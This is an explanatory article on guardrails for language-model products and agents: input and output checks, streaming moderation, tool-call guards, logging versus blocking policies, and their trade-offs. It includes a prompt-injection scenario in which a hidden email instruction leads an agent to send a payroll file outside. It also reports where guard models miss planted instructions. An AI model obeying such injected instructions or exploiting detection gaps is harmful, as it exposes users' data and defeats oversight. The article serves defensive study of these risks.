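An output check alone looks good partly because recent OpenAI models decline so many harmful requests. Cognetti and Krishnamachari used a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which answered 527 of 720 prompts labelled harmful (73.2%). With an input check, it answered 17 (2.4%). Refusals of safe prompts rose from 3 to 27 out of 250 (1.2% to 10.8%), although those prompts came from a test designed to provoke false alarms.

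"Answered" here means only that the response contained no refusal phrase. In a random sample of 40 answered prompts, 34 responses were harmful. This model still behaved very differently from those in the Microsoft and Goodfire study, where 94% of harmful prompts got harmless answers. When a model would probably give a harmful answer to a harmful prompt, little is lost by blocking the prompt.

The researchers also tried letting the model answer prompts with middling scores, then checking those answers. The output check blocked 13 of the 79 responses it examined, but six of those 13 were safe. When the researchers tuned both designs on part of the data and tested them on the rest, the best two-stage design used no output review. They never tested an output check alone, so the experiment shows that an input check can work well with a weak model, but not that it beats an output check. An operator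 can find out whether its own model is weak by sending it harmful prompts with the guardrail off and counting the harmful answers.

Two checks are easier to justify against determined attackers. In Anthropic's tests, the response classifier stopped most of the attacks that got past the prompt classifier. The Microsoft and Goodfire study didn't measure deliberate attacks separately, and its ratio of useful to harmful answers weights every harmful answer equally. For weapons advice, stopping one harmful answer may be worth losing 28 useful ones.

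### Rewriting a flagged response

Hu and colleagues also tried replacing flagged responses instead of blocking them. Small probes first determine whether the system should attempt a safe version of the answer or a refusal that refers to the user's request. Qwen3-4B, a small language model, then writes the replacement, and the original filter checks it. If the filter flags the replacement too, the system blocks the conversation without trying again.

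On the main set, 117 of the 120 replacements passed the second check, and human reviewers judged all 117 harmless and relevant. Usefulness rose by 9.36 points over plain blocking (95% interval 7.76 to 11.04). On ToxicChat, it rose by 3.43 points (2.97 to 3.91). Harmful Exposure stayed the same because the filter had never flagged the remaining harmful responses, so the rewriter never received them. The researchers warn that identical counts in samples of this size don't prove the two methods equally safe.

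The gain in Usefulness also overstates how much users benefited. The probes sent 83 of the 120 flagged responses to be replaced with refusals, so at least 80 of the 117 successful replacements were refusals. Only 16 of the original answers had been harmful, so at least 64 users would have received a refusal in place of a harmless, relevant answer. The study counts each of these refusals as useful. In one example, the user claimed that Hindus were less intelligent than the user's own group. The original answer explained why this was false, while the replacement cited a policy against stereotypes and suggested looking at reliable data. A polite refusal is still better than a standard block message.

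The team also read 109 replacements. The 37 rewritten answers averaged 248 words, down from 382, and the 72 refusals averaged 61 words, down from 326. Some replacements in conversations close to self-harm omitted hotline numbers or other crisis information that the original contained. The team's records don't show how many conversations should have included such information, so nobody can calculate how often this happens. The omission is still serious, because these users may need the information most. Neither metric detects it, because a reply without a hotline number can still count as harmless and relevant.

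Rewriting took an average of 0.47 seconds on the main set, including 0.06 for the probes. The average was 13.8 seconds when language models made the routing decisions, and 17.7 when probes did the routing but GPT-5 did the rewriting. The ToxicChat version averaged 1.6 seconds, and one case in ten took longer than about 3.9. These times exclude the original answer and both filter calls. In the team's tests, calls to Azure's service averaged between 1.07 and 2.22 seconds, mostly because of the network, so the second filter call may take longer than the rewriting. Only users with a flagged response wait for the rewriting and second filter call. Averaged over all conversations in the main set, rewriting adds 0.045 seconds.

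### Agents can do harm before they answer

Suppose an employee asks an agent to summarise a supplier's email, and the email contains a hidden instruction to send the payroll file to an outside address. The agent reads the email, sends the file, and writes an accurate summary. Neither an input check nor an output check would flag anything, because the request and the summary are both harmless. A check on the tool response could have caught the instruction when the email came in, and a check on the tool call could have stopped the agent from sending the file.

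Foundry can run checks at all four points, though Microsoft still offers guardrails for agents only as a preview:

| Intervention point | What Foundry scans | Models | Agents | Effect of a block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User input | The message to the model or agent | Yes | Yes | The model doesn't receive the message |
| Tool call | The proposed action and the data for the tool | No | Yes | The tool doesn't run, and the agent stops until the user writes again |
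| Tool response | Everything the tool returns | No | Yes | The agent stops and doesn't save the content |
| Output | The final response | Yes | Yes | The user doesn't receive the response |

Each point adds roughly 50 to 100 milliseconds, according to Microsoft, and an agent that makes ten tool calls passes through the two middle points ten times. Microsoft lists eight tools that support the tool checks, including Azure AI Search, SharePoint and browser automation. The operator can still switch on the checks for an agent that uses other tools, but they have no effect on those tools. Since an agent's guardrail overrides its model's, the operator can't count on the model's settings to fill a gap.

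In Foundry's guided setup, the operator describes what the agent will do and gets recommendations for matching controls. For an agent that can send emails or change records, Microsoft recommends a task adherence control, which is meant to catch actions that stray from the user's request. For agents that call external tools, it recommends checks on tool responses and spotlighting, a technique that marks outside text so the model is less likely to follow instructions in it. But Microsoft's overview of guardrails lists spotlighting as unavailable for agents, so an operator who follows the recommendation should test whether spotlighting has any effect.

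Systems with several agents can also have gaps. *Guardrails and human review*, OpenAI's guide for developers, states that input checks run only for the first agent in a chain and output checks only for the one that gives the final answer. The guide therefore recommends placing a check next to any tool that changes something in the outside world.

### Why ordinary moderation misses dangerous tool calls

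A detector trained on chat may miss a dangerous tool call even when it runs at the right point. A call that sends a file or pays an invoice contains no hateful or violent language. Whether the call is wrong depends on what the user asked for and where the instruction came from.

*ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models on records of agents at work. When the user's own request was harmful, Llama Guard 3 caught 81.3% of unsafe tool calls and Qwen3Guard caught 85.0%. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool responses contain planted instructions, Llama Guard 3 caught 21.9% and Qwen3Guard 1.7%. The language model GPT-4o caught every unsafe call there, but its accuracy implies that it also flagged about 62% of the safe ones. TS-Guard, the paper's own model, is trained to compare each proposed call with the user's request and the agent's earlier steps. It caught 89.5% of unsafe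 calls, with an overall accuracy of 91.7%.

Based on these figures, an operator who checks tool calls only for the usual harm categories will probably miss most prompt injections. Checks on tool calls need a detector that also receives the user's request and the task history.

In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when such a detector can stop a live agent. Their 4-billion-parameter guard model checks each tool call before it runs. Across AgentDojo and the similar AgentDyn benchmark, it cut the average rate of successful attacks by 77.3%, to 1.2% on AgentDojo and 9.3% on AgentDyn, while the agent's average score on legitimate tasks fell by only 2.8 points. On AgentHarm, which tests harmful requests from users, the score for malicious actions fell from 22.8 to 3.4, but completion of harmless tasks also fell from 70.9% to 52.8%, a larger loss than on the other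 two benchmarks. The benchmarks didn't include attackers who adapt to the guard, so it may be less effective in practice.

Stopping the agent, as Foundry does, also abandons the legitimate task that an attacker interrupted. Mou and colleagues instead returned the guard's feedback to the agent so it could choose another action. This reduced harmful tool calls by an average of 65% and raised the completion of legitimate tasks under attack by about 10%. OpenAI recommends pausing for human approval before actions that are hard to undo, such as cancelling an order. A person accepts or rejects the proposed call, and the same run continues.

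## How can an answer be checked while it is still being written?

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and most chat products stream the text, showing it as it arrives. Streaming makes a slow model feel much faster. NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* gives timings for 20 requests to GPT-4o through its guardrail service. The first words took 3.7 seconds on average without streaming and 0.55 seconds with it. The slowest request took 7.4 seconds without streaming and 0.9 seconds with it.

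An output check needs some text to work on, so the operator must either hold words back until the detector has checked them or show them first and risk having to retract them. NVIDIA's fast result probably comes from showing them first, because the service checked chunks of 200 tokens and GPT-4o can hardly write that many in half a second. A setting named "stream_first" was also on during the test, which supports this explanation. The 0.55 seconds is therefore a poor estimate of how soon a reader could get text that has already passed a check.

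### Hold the text back, or show it first

The most cautious option is to wait for the whole answer before checking it. The security product described in F5's *streaming support* does this on its OpenAI, Google and Anthropic endpoints, even when the application asks for a stream. It collects the full response and delivers it in one piece. The detector can examine the answer in full context, but the user sees nothing until both the answer and the check are complete.

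A guardrail can instead buffer a short stretch of text, check it, release it and start on the next. Amazon Bedrock does this by default, and AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* calls it synchronous mode. Azure's default is similar, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering*. The text then appears in bursts, which some developers mistake for a fault. *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting page for the developer toolkit AI SDK, says users have reported fixing this by switching Azure to its Asynchronous Filter. This makes the text flow smoothly, but only because Azure no longer checks it before showing it.

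In asynchronous mode, both services send text to the reader immediately and run the detector behind it:

| Mode | When the reader gets the text | What happens on a violation | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock synchronous (default) | After the scan | The guardrail acts before the chunk goes out | Each chunk arrives later |
| Bedrock asynchronous | At once | The guardrail blocks later chunks | No masking of sensitive data |
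| Azure default | After the scan | An error replaces the chunk | Text arrives in bursts |
| Azure Asynchronous Filter | At once | The stream stops, within about 1,000 characters of the violation | The application has to remove text already on screen |

Bedrock can't mask personal data in asynchronous mode, presumably because the reader may see a card number before the detector finds it. On Azure, Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment, its promise to defend customers against certain copyright claims, may not cover text that the asynchronous filter flags only after display.

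Microsoft's *Content streaming*, a newer guide, recommends the default for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries and for any application that can't retract text it has already shown. It suggests the Asynchronous Filter for internal development tools and creative writing assistants. The filter was once a preview for approved customers but is now generally available to anyone with permission to change the filtering policy.

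The buffered modes also require choosing how much text to hold. By default, Bedrock's agents apply the guardrail every 50 characters, according to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026). A 600-word answer has about 3,600 characters, so it needs about 72 checks at that setting, or four at 1,000-character intervals. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* describes the same choice for an AI gateway that sends text to Amazon's service. A smaller buffer lets the gateway reject a response sooner but may require more calls to the service.

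A small buffer also gives the detector less text to judge if it receives only the new chunk, so NVIDIA's default settings add 50 tokens of context to each 200-token chunk. Even with that context, buffering can't take back a chunk that has already passed. The reader will already have steps one and two of a set of instructions if it becomes recognisably dangerous only at step three.

### How many words get through before the cut?

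With Azure's limit of about 1,000 characters, a reader may receive some 165 words of forbidden text, enough for a short recipe, before the stream stops. This estimate assumes an average of about six characters per English word, including the space.

How much of the passage anyone reads depends on whether the application deletes it or only stops the stream. Suppose the model writes 60 words per second and the reader gets through four. The 165 words appear in just under three seconds, by which time the reader has read about 11. If the application then deletes the passage, as Microsoft recommends, an ordinary reader gets no further, but if it only stops the stream, all 165 words stay on the screen. Someone who records the stream keeps all of them even if the application deletes the passage.

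One of Microsoft's sample streams comes close to the limit. A user asks for the lyrics of a well-known song, and the model starts to recite them. The verdict that stops the stream covers characters 65 to 1,056 and arrives after the lyrics have been sent. AWS gives no comparable limit for Bedrock's asynchronous mode, saying only that inappropriate text may appear until the scan finishes.

### Running the input check alongside the model

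An operator can also save time on the input check. If the model waits for the check, the delay before the first word is the sum of the two times. If both start together, the delay is the longer of the two:

one after the other: *c* + *g*

at the same time: max(*c*, *g*)

Here *c* is the time the check takes and *g* is the time the model needs to produce its first word. In this invented example, *g* is 0.5 seconds and the model then writes 80 tokens per second:

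| | Fast check (0.3 s) | Slow check (1.2 s) |
|---|---|---|
| First word, one after the other | 0.8 s | 1.7 s |
| First word, at the same time | 0.5 s | 1.2 s |
| Tokens written before a refusal | 0 | 56 |

The fast check adds no delay when it runs in parallel. The slow one still adds 0.7 seconds, during which the application has to hold back the model's first words so that the user doesn't see the start of an answer to a prompt that the guardrail then rejects.

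Parallel checking wastes computation on every refused prompt. With the slow check, the waste is 56 tokens of output plus the computation used to process the prompt, which may be the larger part if the prompt contains long documents. If the guardrail refuses one prompt in 500 and a normal answer has 400 tokens, the wasted output is about 0.03% of the total. If it refuses half of all prompts, as it might during an attack, the wasted output rises to about 12%. These figures assume that the application cancels the model's run as soon as the check fails.

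The customer may have to pay for the wasted text. According to Microsoft's older page, a refused prompt incurs a charge for both prompt and completion tokens because the filtering is asynchronous. The newer guide lists only a charge for evaluating the prompt. For agents, the greater risk is that a tool runs before the check finishes.

### Checking one sentence while the model writes the next

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same overlap to output by putting a hidden buffer between the language model and the reader. Each time the language model completes a sentence, a guard model with 4 billion parameters checks the question and everything written so far, while the language model writes the next sentence into the buffer. The reader sees only sentences that have passed.

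The team estimated the delay by replaying answers that averaged 160 tokens in 16 chunks, with 36 milliseconds per check. A single check at the end adds 36 milliseconds. Pausing the model to check every chunk adds 576 milliseconds (16 × 36). Checking each chunk while the model writes the next adds only 36 milliseconds, because only the last check runs after the model has finished writing. This holds as long as the model takes longer to write a chunk than the guard takes to check it. At 320 tokens per second, the model writes chunks faster than the guard can check them, and the delay rises to 102.5 milliseconds. The reader also has to wait for the model to complete the first sentence.

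A guard on the same premises as the model can easily keep up with its output, but a cloud service may not. In tests by Hu and colleagues, calls to Azure's service took at least 1.07 seconds on average. A model writing 80 tokens per second produces about 86 tokens in that time. If the calls run one after another, each chunk sent for checking must be at least that long, or the checks will fall further behind the model.

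SentGuard caught an average of 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences across five test sets, and wrongly stopped 7.41% of harmless ones. On the same sets, a version of Qwen3Guard that judges every token averaged 69.6% and 9.3%. SentGuard's false-positive rate ranged from about 4.5% on two of the sets to 15.2% on another. It catches unsafe answers early partly because it was trained on unfinished answers. Training it only on complete answers reduced the share it caught within two sentences from 88.7% to 61.3% on WildGuardTest, one of the five sets.

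### Why guards that judge every token raise false alarms

A guard that checks every token can stop an answer sooner, but it also has many more chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flags one harmless token in 10,000 and its errors are independent, the chance that it stops a harmless 500-token answer is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰, or about 5%. Partial text is also ambiguous. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which describes a guard for streamed answers, notes that reacting early may interrupt a legitimate educational answer, while waiting for certainty may let usable instructions through.

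In *Kelp*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) dealt with this problem in training. Kelp is a network of 20 million parameters that takes the protected model's activations as input, as a linear probe does. It also keeps a running memory of risk, which changes quickly with strong evidence and slowly with weak evidence. The team had labels only for whole answers, so they trained Kelp to treat the first ten tokens as harmless and to match the answer's label on the last ten. They also penalised scores that jumped about or fell after rising.

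This training made a large difference on the WildGuard test set. Without it, a version with the memory had an F1 of 84.3 when only the score at the last token counted, and 50.9 when any token could trigger a block. Letting any token trigger a block can't lower recall, so false alarms must account for the whole drop. With the training, the two scores were 84.6 and 83.3. On another test set, S-Eval, F1 didn't drop like this even without the training.

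Kelp adds 0.42 milliseconds per token, which increased the time to write 1,024 tokens from 22.68 to 23.10 seconds. In a test of live blocking, it cut the share of harmful answers from 16.5% to 2.0%. The model's score on a general test of helpfulness fell only from 7.74 to 7.66 out of 10, though that test isn't designed to provoke false alarms.

*FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adds a second check before stopping the text. In the paper's example, a token-level guard may cut off an answer about preventing overdoses at the word "overdose". When FreoStream's small guard flags a token, a second version of the same model predicts how the answer will continue, reasons about the whole and classifies it as safe or unsafe. The system blocks the answer only if both results are "unsafe".

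On four sets of sensitive but harmless questions, the average over-refusal rate was 28.37% for the ordinary guard of this size and 7.20% for FreoStream. Without the second opinion, FreoStream's rate was 28.71%, about the same as the ordinary guard's. The second opinion also let slightly more attacks through, 12.51% instead of 12.03%. The model keeps writing while the verifier reasons, so an application that shows text as it is written may display more of a harmful answer than it would with the first guard alone.

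### Forecasting where an answer is going

Most streaming guards check whether the text so far already breaks a rule. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) describes StreamGuard, a guard trained to estimate whether the text is likely to break one later. An opening such as "To build a bomb, first you must" contains no instructions yet, but most continuations would.

To create the training data, the team took unfinished answers and had four language models write four continuations of each. A safety model scored every completed answer between 0 and 1, and the average became the target for the unfinished text:

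target = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*₁₆) / 16

If 12 of the 16 continuations score 1 and the rest score 0, the target is 0.75. StreamGuard learns to predict this number directly, so it doesn't generate any continuations when in use.

The team tested StreamGuard on 813 unsafe answers and counted a block as on time if it came before the end of the first unsafe sentence. The 8-billion-parameter version was on time for 92.6% of them and missed 4.9%. A Qwen3Guard model of the same size, trained to find the point where an answer becomes unsafe, was on time for 89.9% and missed 7.9%. Their false-positive rates on harmless answers that resemble unsafe ones were 4.5% and 4.6%.

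The researchers also trained versions on the highest or lowest of the 16 scores instead of the average. This shows the price of reacting earlier, because everything else stayed the same:

| Training target | Blocked on time | Missed | Harmless answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 95.1% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| Average score | 92.6% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Lowest score | 82.5% | 8.6% | 4.1% |

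Using the highest score instead of the average stops another 2.5% of unsafe answers on time, but also flags another 2.3% of harmless ones. Harmless answers are far more common in real traffic, so most operators would be worse off.

The test provides little evidence about answers that turn harmful late, because in 91% of its examples the harm is in the first sentence. *HaloGuard 2.0* argues more broadly that the harmful answers in such test sets almost always start out harmful, so a guard could do well by reading only the prompt. An operator worried about role-play that drifts or a conversation that escalates slowly should test a streaming guard on answers that begin harmlessly.

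### A guard inside the serving engine

Large models run on a serving engine, software that processes many users' requests together on the same hardware. Even a tiny guard can slow the engine down if it has to wait for the guard's scores. *PGuard* (2026), from a team at Alibaba, describes a guard that fits into the schedule of the SGLang engine. Like Kelp, the guard works from the model's activations. It can update its memory at every token but compute a risk score only at every tenth, and it sends scores out without making the engine wait. On a model with 122 billion parameters, it added between 0.82% and 2.26% to the total time.

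PGuard also speeds up the input check by scoring the prompt while the model processes it, so the result is ready before the model writes the first word. The operator doesn't have to wait for a separate check or waste output on a prompt that is then blocked.

Of the unsafe answers that PGuard detected, it flagged 86.3% within the first tenth of the text, which would be the first 60 words of a 600-word answer. That figure excludes the unsafe answers PGuard missed, and it comes from scoring every token. On ordinary text conversations, PGuard's versions flagged an average of 2.32% to 2.80% of responses. FreoStream's rate was much higher, at 7.20%, but its test questions were chosen to look dangerous. At PGuard's rate, a chatbot would still interrupt about one answer in 40. The PGuard team also describes a cascade with a slower reasoning guard as the second stage.

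Like other probes, Kelp and PGuard need access to the model's activations. SentGuard and StreamGuard need only the text, so a company could place either between its users and a closed model from another supplier.

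## What changes when a guardrail logs, blocks, or does both?

A detector only classifies text. A separate setting determines whether the guardrail then blocks the text, changes it or only logs the result. Two companies can therefore run the same detector at the same threshold and protect their users differently, because one blocks the text it flags and the other only logs it.

The two basic policies are log-only, which records a detection and lets the content through unchanged, and block-and-log, which withholds the content and records the event. Each vendor has its own names for them. The table also covers the AI gateway described in agentgateway's *About guardrails* and the guardrails in Databricks, a data platform.

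| Product | Record only | Stop the content | Other actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow | Log only | Block and log | Redirect (sensitive topics) |
| Amazon Bedrock | Detect | Block | Mask (sensitive information) |
| Google Model Armor | Inspect only | Inspect and block | None |
| Microsoft Foundry | Annotate (models only) | Annotate and block | None |
| Cloudflare | Flag | Block | None |
| agentgateway | Audit | Reject | Mask (fixed patterns) |
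| Databricks | Log | Block | Sanitize (custom guardrails) |

A setting in the "record only" column doesn't always leave a stored record. According to AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, Bedrock's detect mode returns the guardrail's findings to the application in a trace, so they last only if something saves the trace. Model Armor starts in inspect-only mode when an operator applies it to a whole project on Google's Gemini platform. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the operator must also turn on Cloud Logging to see the results. Without logging, Model Armor blocks nothing in this mode and nobody can see what it found.

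Microsoft Foundry offers "annotate" for models but not for agents, so an operator can't try out an agent's guardrail there without also letting it block.

### ServiceNow's settings

A ServiceNow administrator switches on offensive-content detection for one workflow at a time, such as IT support or HR. ServiceNow's *Activate offensiveness protection for generative AI* lists two actions. Guardian can log offensive output but still show it to the user, or it can log the output and put a standard error message in its place. The administrator also picks a severity level, where Low flags even slight offence and High flags only extreme content. Barnes, in *Configuring Now Assist Guardian*, calls this scale counterintuitive because Low is the strictest setting.

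The product ships with offensive-content detection turned off. Prompt injection detection is on by default, but it only logs attempts until an administrator changes the setting, according to ServiceNow's *Configure prompt injection attack protection*. The settings for AI agents offer the same choice between "Log" and "Block and log", and administrators can switch between them at any time, according to ServiceNow's *Enable Now Assist Guardian for AI agents*.

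Blocking can confuse the people it affects. In ServiceNow, a support worker whose request for a summary triggers the guardrail sees "There was an error summarizing your incident" and can't override the block, according to Snyder, a ServiceNow employee who answers customers' questions about the product. The message could also describe an outage, so the worker may try again or report a fault. According to Cloudflare's *Set up Guardrails*, the company's gateway sends the application a message that security settings blocked the content, with different error codes for prompts and responses, so the application can tell the user what happened. A clear explanation helps an honest user rephrase a question, but it also helps an attacker find out which wordings get through.

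A block can be unhelpful even when the detector is right. Suppose the incident notes contain a customer's insults. The text is offensive, but the support worker needs the summary even more because the customer is angry, so logging without blocking would serve the worker better.

The operator gets much the same information under both policies. ServiceNow logs information about the request, the conversation and any feedback from the user, along with a code for one of 16 categories of offensive content. A dashboard shows the number and percentage of flagged requests by category and by function, according to ServiceNow's *Now Assist Guardian analytics*. But the product doesn't notify an employee's manager, so a log-only guardrail protects people only if someone reads the log and acts on it. Rencore, which sells governance software, rates it a medium-severity problem if a ServiceNow guardrail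 is active but all four of its protections are in log-only mode.

### Can a guardrail block without keeping a log?

ServiceNow says customers can set a custom guardrail to log events, block content, or both, which implies that a guardrail can block without logging. Its other documentation doesn't show that option. *ServiceNow Now Assist Guardian*, by ServiceNow employee MdKamranA, describes only log-only and block-and-log modes. The script that connects a custom guardrail passes on whether the guardrail flagged the text and, optionally, which categories it found. ServiceNow's *Create a custom guardian* states that the categories are for logging only, and the setup form has no field for an action. The action probably comes from the ordinary settings, which offer two choices, and "block content" is probably loose wording for block-and-log.

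Other products allow blocking without a stored log because they treat logging and blocking as independent settings. A Cloudflare customer can set a category to "block" and use the controls described in Cloudflare's *Logging* to turn off logs for the whole gateway or for a single request. Model Armor also has separate switches for blocking and logging. The application still receives an error for each block, so it could keep its own count. Changing the log setting through Cloudflare's API switches the guardrail off unless the same update repeats the guardrail settings.

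Blocking without logging has only one advantage, which is privacy. Without a log, the operator can't investigate a complaint about a wrongly blocked question or notice that one user has tried forty versions of the same attack. The operator also can't tell whether the threshold is too strict, because that would require reviewing the blocked texts.

A compromise is to keep the log entry without the prompt or response. Cloudflare's *Log AI Gateway request metadata without storing payloads* (2026) describes an option, added in March 2026, to store only details such as the model, status code, cost and duration. Such a log can show when failures cluster, but not whether a particular block was right.

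### Why most flags can be wrong

Whether to log, block or do both depends heavily on how rare violations are. Suppose an assistant receives 100,000 requests, 100 of which violate policy, and its detector has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The detector flags 90 of the 100 violations and 999 of the 99,900 harmless requests, so only 90 of its 1,089 flags, or about 8%, are correct.

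That 8% is the detector's precision, and the general formula is:

precision = *r* × *p* ÷ [*r* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)]

Here *p* is the share of requests that violate policy, *r* is recall and *f* is the false-positive rate. Perfect recall would raise the share of flags that are correct only from 8% to 9%, while cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 47%. If 5% of requests were violations instead of 0.1%, 83% of the original detector's flags would be correct. A detector can therefore do very well on a test set that is half harmful and still produce mostly false alarms in an office where violations are rare.

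| Policy | What users see | What the operator learns | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-only | Every answer, unchanged | 1,089 flagged texts to review | All 100 violations go ahead, unless the model refuses |
| Block-and-log | An error in place of 1,089 exchanges | The same 1,089 texts, plus complaints | 10 violations go ahead, and 999 harmless requests fail |
| Block without a log | The same errors | Only what users complain about | The same, and nobody can find the mistakes |

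Blocking stops 90 violations but causes 999 failed requests, or about 11 for each violation. It is worthwhile if an average violation does more than 11 times as much damage as a failed request. A successful attack that extracts salary records does that much damage, but a rude phrase in an internal summary probably doesn't. In line with this, Barnes suggests that systems the public uses should block prompt injection but only log offensive content until the company has reviewed what the detector flags. For high-security environments, she suggests blocking both.

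Logging without blocking also takes up reviewers' time. If a reviewer spends a minute on each of the 1,089 entries, they will work for about 18 hours and find one real violation for every 12 entries.

### Starting in log-only mode

ServiceNow, AWS and agentgateway all recommend monitoring a guardrail before letting it block, and Cloudflare's *Set up Data Loss Prevention (DLP)* gives the same advice for its sensitive-data detector. The main reason is false alarms, which is also why, according to Snyder, ServiceNow leaves most of its guardrails off at first. In log-only mode, the operator can count the 999 harmless requests that blocking would have stopped, without those users noticing anything.

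Barnes suggests starting at Low severity, which produces the fullest log. If each entry includes a score or confidence level, the operator can use the same log to count the texts a less sensitive setting would have flagged. Bedrock's trace makes this possible. In AWS's example, a filter at its highest strength detects violence with low confidence and takes no action. The operator can see that the filter would have blocked this text if set to block, and that a lower strength might not have.

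A log of detections omits the violations that the detector missed. In the example, the 10 missed violations are among the 98,911 requests that the detector passed. A random sample of 1,000 of these would have about a 10% chance of containing at least one violation. For a 95% chance, reviewers would have to read about 25,600. It takes less work to test the guardrail on texts known to break the rules and count how many it catches, or to review requests that scored just below the threshold. Neither method gives the exact recall on real traffic, since test texts may be easier to catch than real violations and some violations score far below the threshold.

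Sampling requires a record of the requests that passed the guardrail checks. Cloudflare logs all requests, including these. If a product stores only detections, the operator has to keep a separate sample of the other traffic.

A log-only trial also can't show how people respond to being blocked. An attacker who gets an error message will try another wording, but nobody gets one during the trial. The trial also lets every violation go ahead. That may be acceptable for a chatbot that summarises tickets, but an agent that can send files might send one to an attacker. Such an agent is better tried out on test data, or with a person approving each action.

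A guardrail that only logs can be as slow and expensive as one that blocks. On agentgateway, a guardrail in audit mode still calls the outside safety service, adding the same delay and fees as one that blocks. By default, it also rejects traffic if that call fails.

At ServiceNow, Barnes warns that blocking slows responses, while Snyder expects no noticeable delay because the check runs alongside the main model. Both could be right, because only the check on the prompt can run alongside the model from the start, and blocking also makes the user wait for the check on the answer. In log-only mode, ServiceNow can run detection after the model has finished, so the user never waits for it.

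### What the log contains and who can read it

A guardrail log often stores the text that the guardrail flagged. Model Armor's log entries include the prompt, the response and the evaluation results, according to Google Cloud's *Configure logging*. In the base-rate example, such a log would hold 999 harmless messages labelled as violations and 90 real violations. A manager who reads only the labels could misjudge the people who wrote the messages.

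ServiceNow logs detections of sensitive topics, offensive content and prompt injection, according to its *Export Now Assist Guardian logs*. If a company sets an HR assistant's sensitive-topic filter to catch harassment complaints, the log may become a record of employees who tried to complain. Exporting the logs requires an administrator role, and the company should consider who holds it, because the administrator could be a colleague of the person named in a complaint.

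Masking or blocking personal data doesn't necessarily keep it out of the logs. If Bedrock customers choose to log their calls to models, the log always contains the original request, whatever the guardrail did with it, according to AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters*. The guardrail's trace also includes the original value of each match so that the application can use it. In an example from the security company Prowler, the user saw a placeholder instead of a card number, but the log contained the full number. Prowler found the same with a blocked message.

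Datadog, which sells monitoring software, has a Bedrock security rule that requires blocking sensitive data instead of masking it, partly to keep the data out of logs. But according to AWS, the request log stores the unmodified input in both cases. Blocking is still useful for keeping the data away from the model.

Operators have several ways to limit the risk:

- **Redact the stored copy.** TrueFoundry can remove email addresses and US social security numbers from what it stores. AWS can mask sensitive values when someone views a log.
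- **Skip the text for some users.** TrueFoundry's example is a finance team whose requests and responses it never stores.
- **Encrypt the log.** In its product for controlling employees' use of services such as ChatGPT, Cloudflare encrypts prompts and responses with a key from the customer so that Cloudflare itself can't read them.
- **Delete entries sooner.** NetBird's *Log Collection & Retention* lets customers keep access logs for 7 to 90 days or indefinitely.

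Redacting logs usually preserves the most value, since a reviewer can often tell that a flag was wrong without seeing a redacted telephone number. Short retention makes it harder to spot a slow attack or handle a late complaint. According to Snyder, ServiceNow's monitoring table keeps data for 30 days, so an investigation that starts two months after an incident may find no record of it there.

Customers can't always choose whether their traffic is kept. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Claude Fable 5 and models of similar capability for 30 days, even when it comes through other companies' platforms. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* confirms that these models aren't available with zero data retention. The company promises not to train on this data and to log every time an employee looks at it. It wants the data partly to detect attacks spread over many requests and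 to reduce false positives. Keeping all traffic also lets Anthropic look for anything its guardrails missed, which a log of detections alone would not contain.

### Masking part of a message

A guardrail can also remove only the offending part of the text, which is a middle option between logging and blocking. Bedrock's mask action replaces a detected name or address with a label such as {NAME}. It originally worked only on responses, so a prompt containing personal data had to be blocked or let through. AWS extended it to prompts because legitimate questions often contain such details. When masking is triggered by mistake, the user loses one word instead of the whole answer, although the answer may be worse if it depended on that word.

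Masking works only when the violation is a short, separable piece of text. When it isn't, as in a threatening letter, the closest equivalent is to have another model rewrite the whole text.

Masking also has gaps that an operator may not expect. Bedrock's filter for personal data skips what the model sends to a tool, what the tool returns and the tool's description, so a customer's email address that an agent writes to a file stays unmasked. Model Armor can produce a masked version of a text but doesn't pass it back to Google's Gemini platform, so in inspect-and-block mode it blocks the text instead. A harmless question containing a telephone number would then get no answer, even if the operator expected the number to be masked.

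On agentgateway, the mask action has no effect when a response streams to the user. The personal data goes through unchanged, and this gap is harder to notice because the user gets no error and the gateway records no event. Operators who stream responses there have to use the reject action instead.

### Handing the conversation to a person

When an employee sends a message about bullying or thoughts of self-harm, ServiceNow's sensitive-topic filter offers a live agent or an HR case. This is much better than an error message, which would leave the employee without help.

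The filter recognises topics from sample phrases, and administrators can add their own. Snyder gives the example of a filter that has "reset password" as a sample phrase but may miss "unlock my account". ServiceNow's engineers noticed the settings page slowing down at around 800 phrases.

False alarms do little harm because the employee can override the filter, so the company can use a more sensitive filter if it has enough staff. If staff spent ten minutes talking to the employee behind each of the 1,089 flags in the example, they would spend about 180 hours, most of it on harmless requests. The override lets many of the employees with harmless requests leave the process before they reach staff. Once an employee continues with the redirection, for instance by starting an HR case, ServiceNow stops checking that conversation for sensitive topics.

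### Passing the request to a weaker model

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers that flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). The less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers flagged requests instead, and Anthropic tells the user. Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers strict and, at launch, sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. It acknowledged that the guardrails might stop some harmless requests at first (Fortune, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public*, 2026).

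In early data, more than 95% of sessions had no fallback. Many of the remaining sessions were probably harmless, because serious misuse is rare and the biology classifier was so broad, but the figure doesn't measure how many. A wrong flag does less damage with a fallback than with a block, since a student asking about vaccines still gets a good answer. If a wrong fallback harms a user a tenth as much as a failed request, the operator can accept ten times as many wrong flags for the same benefit.

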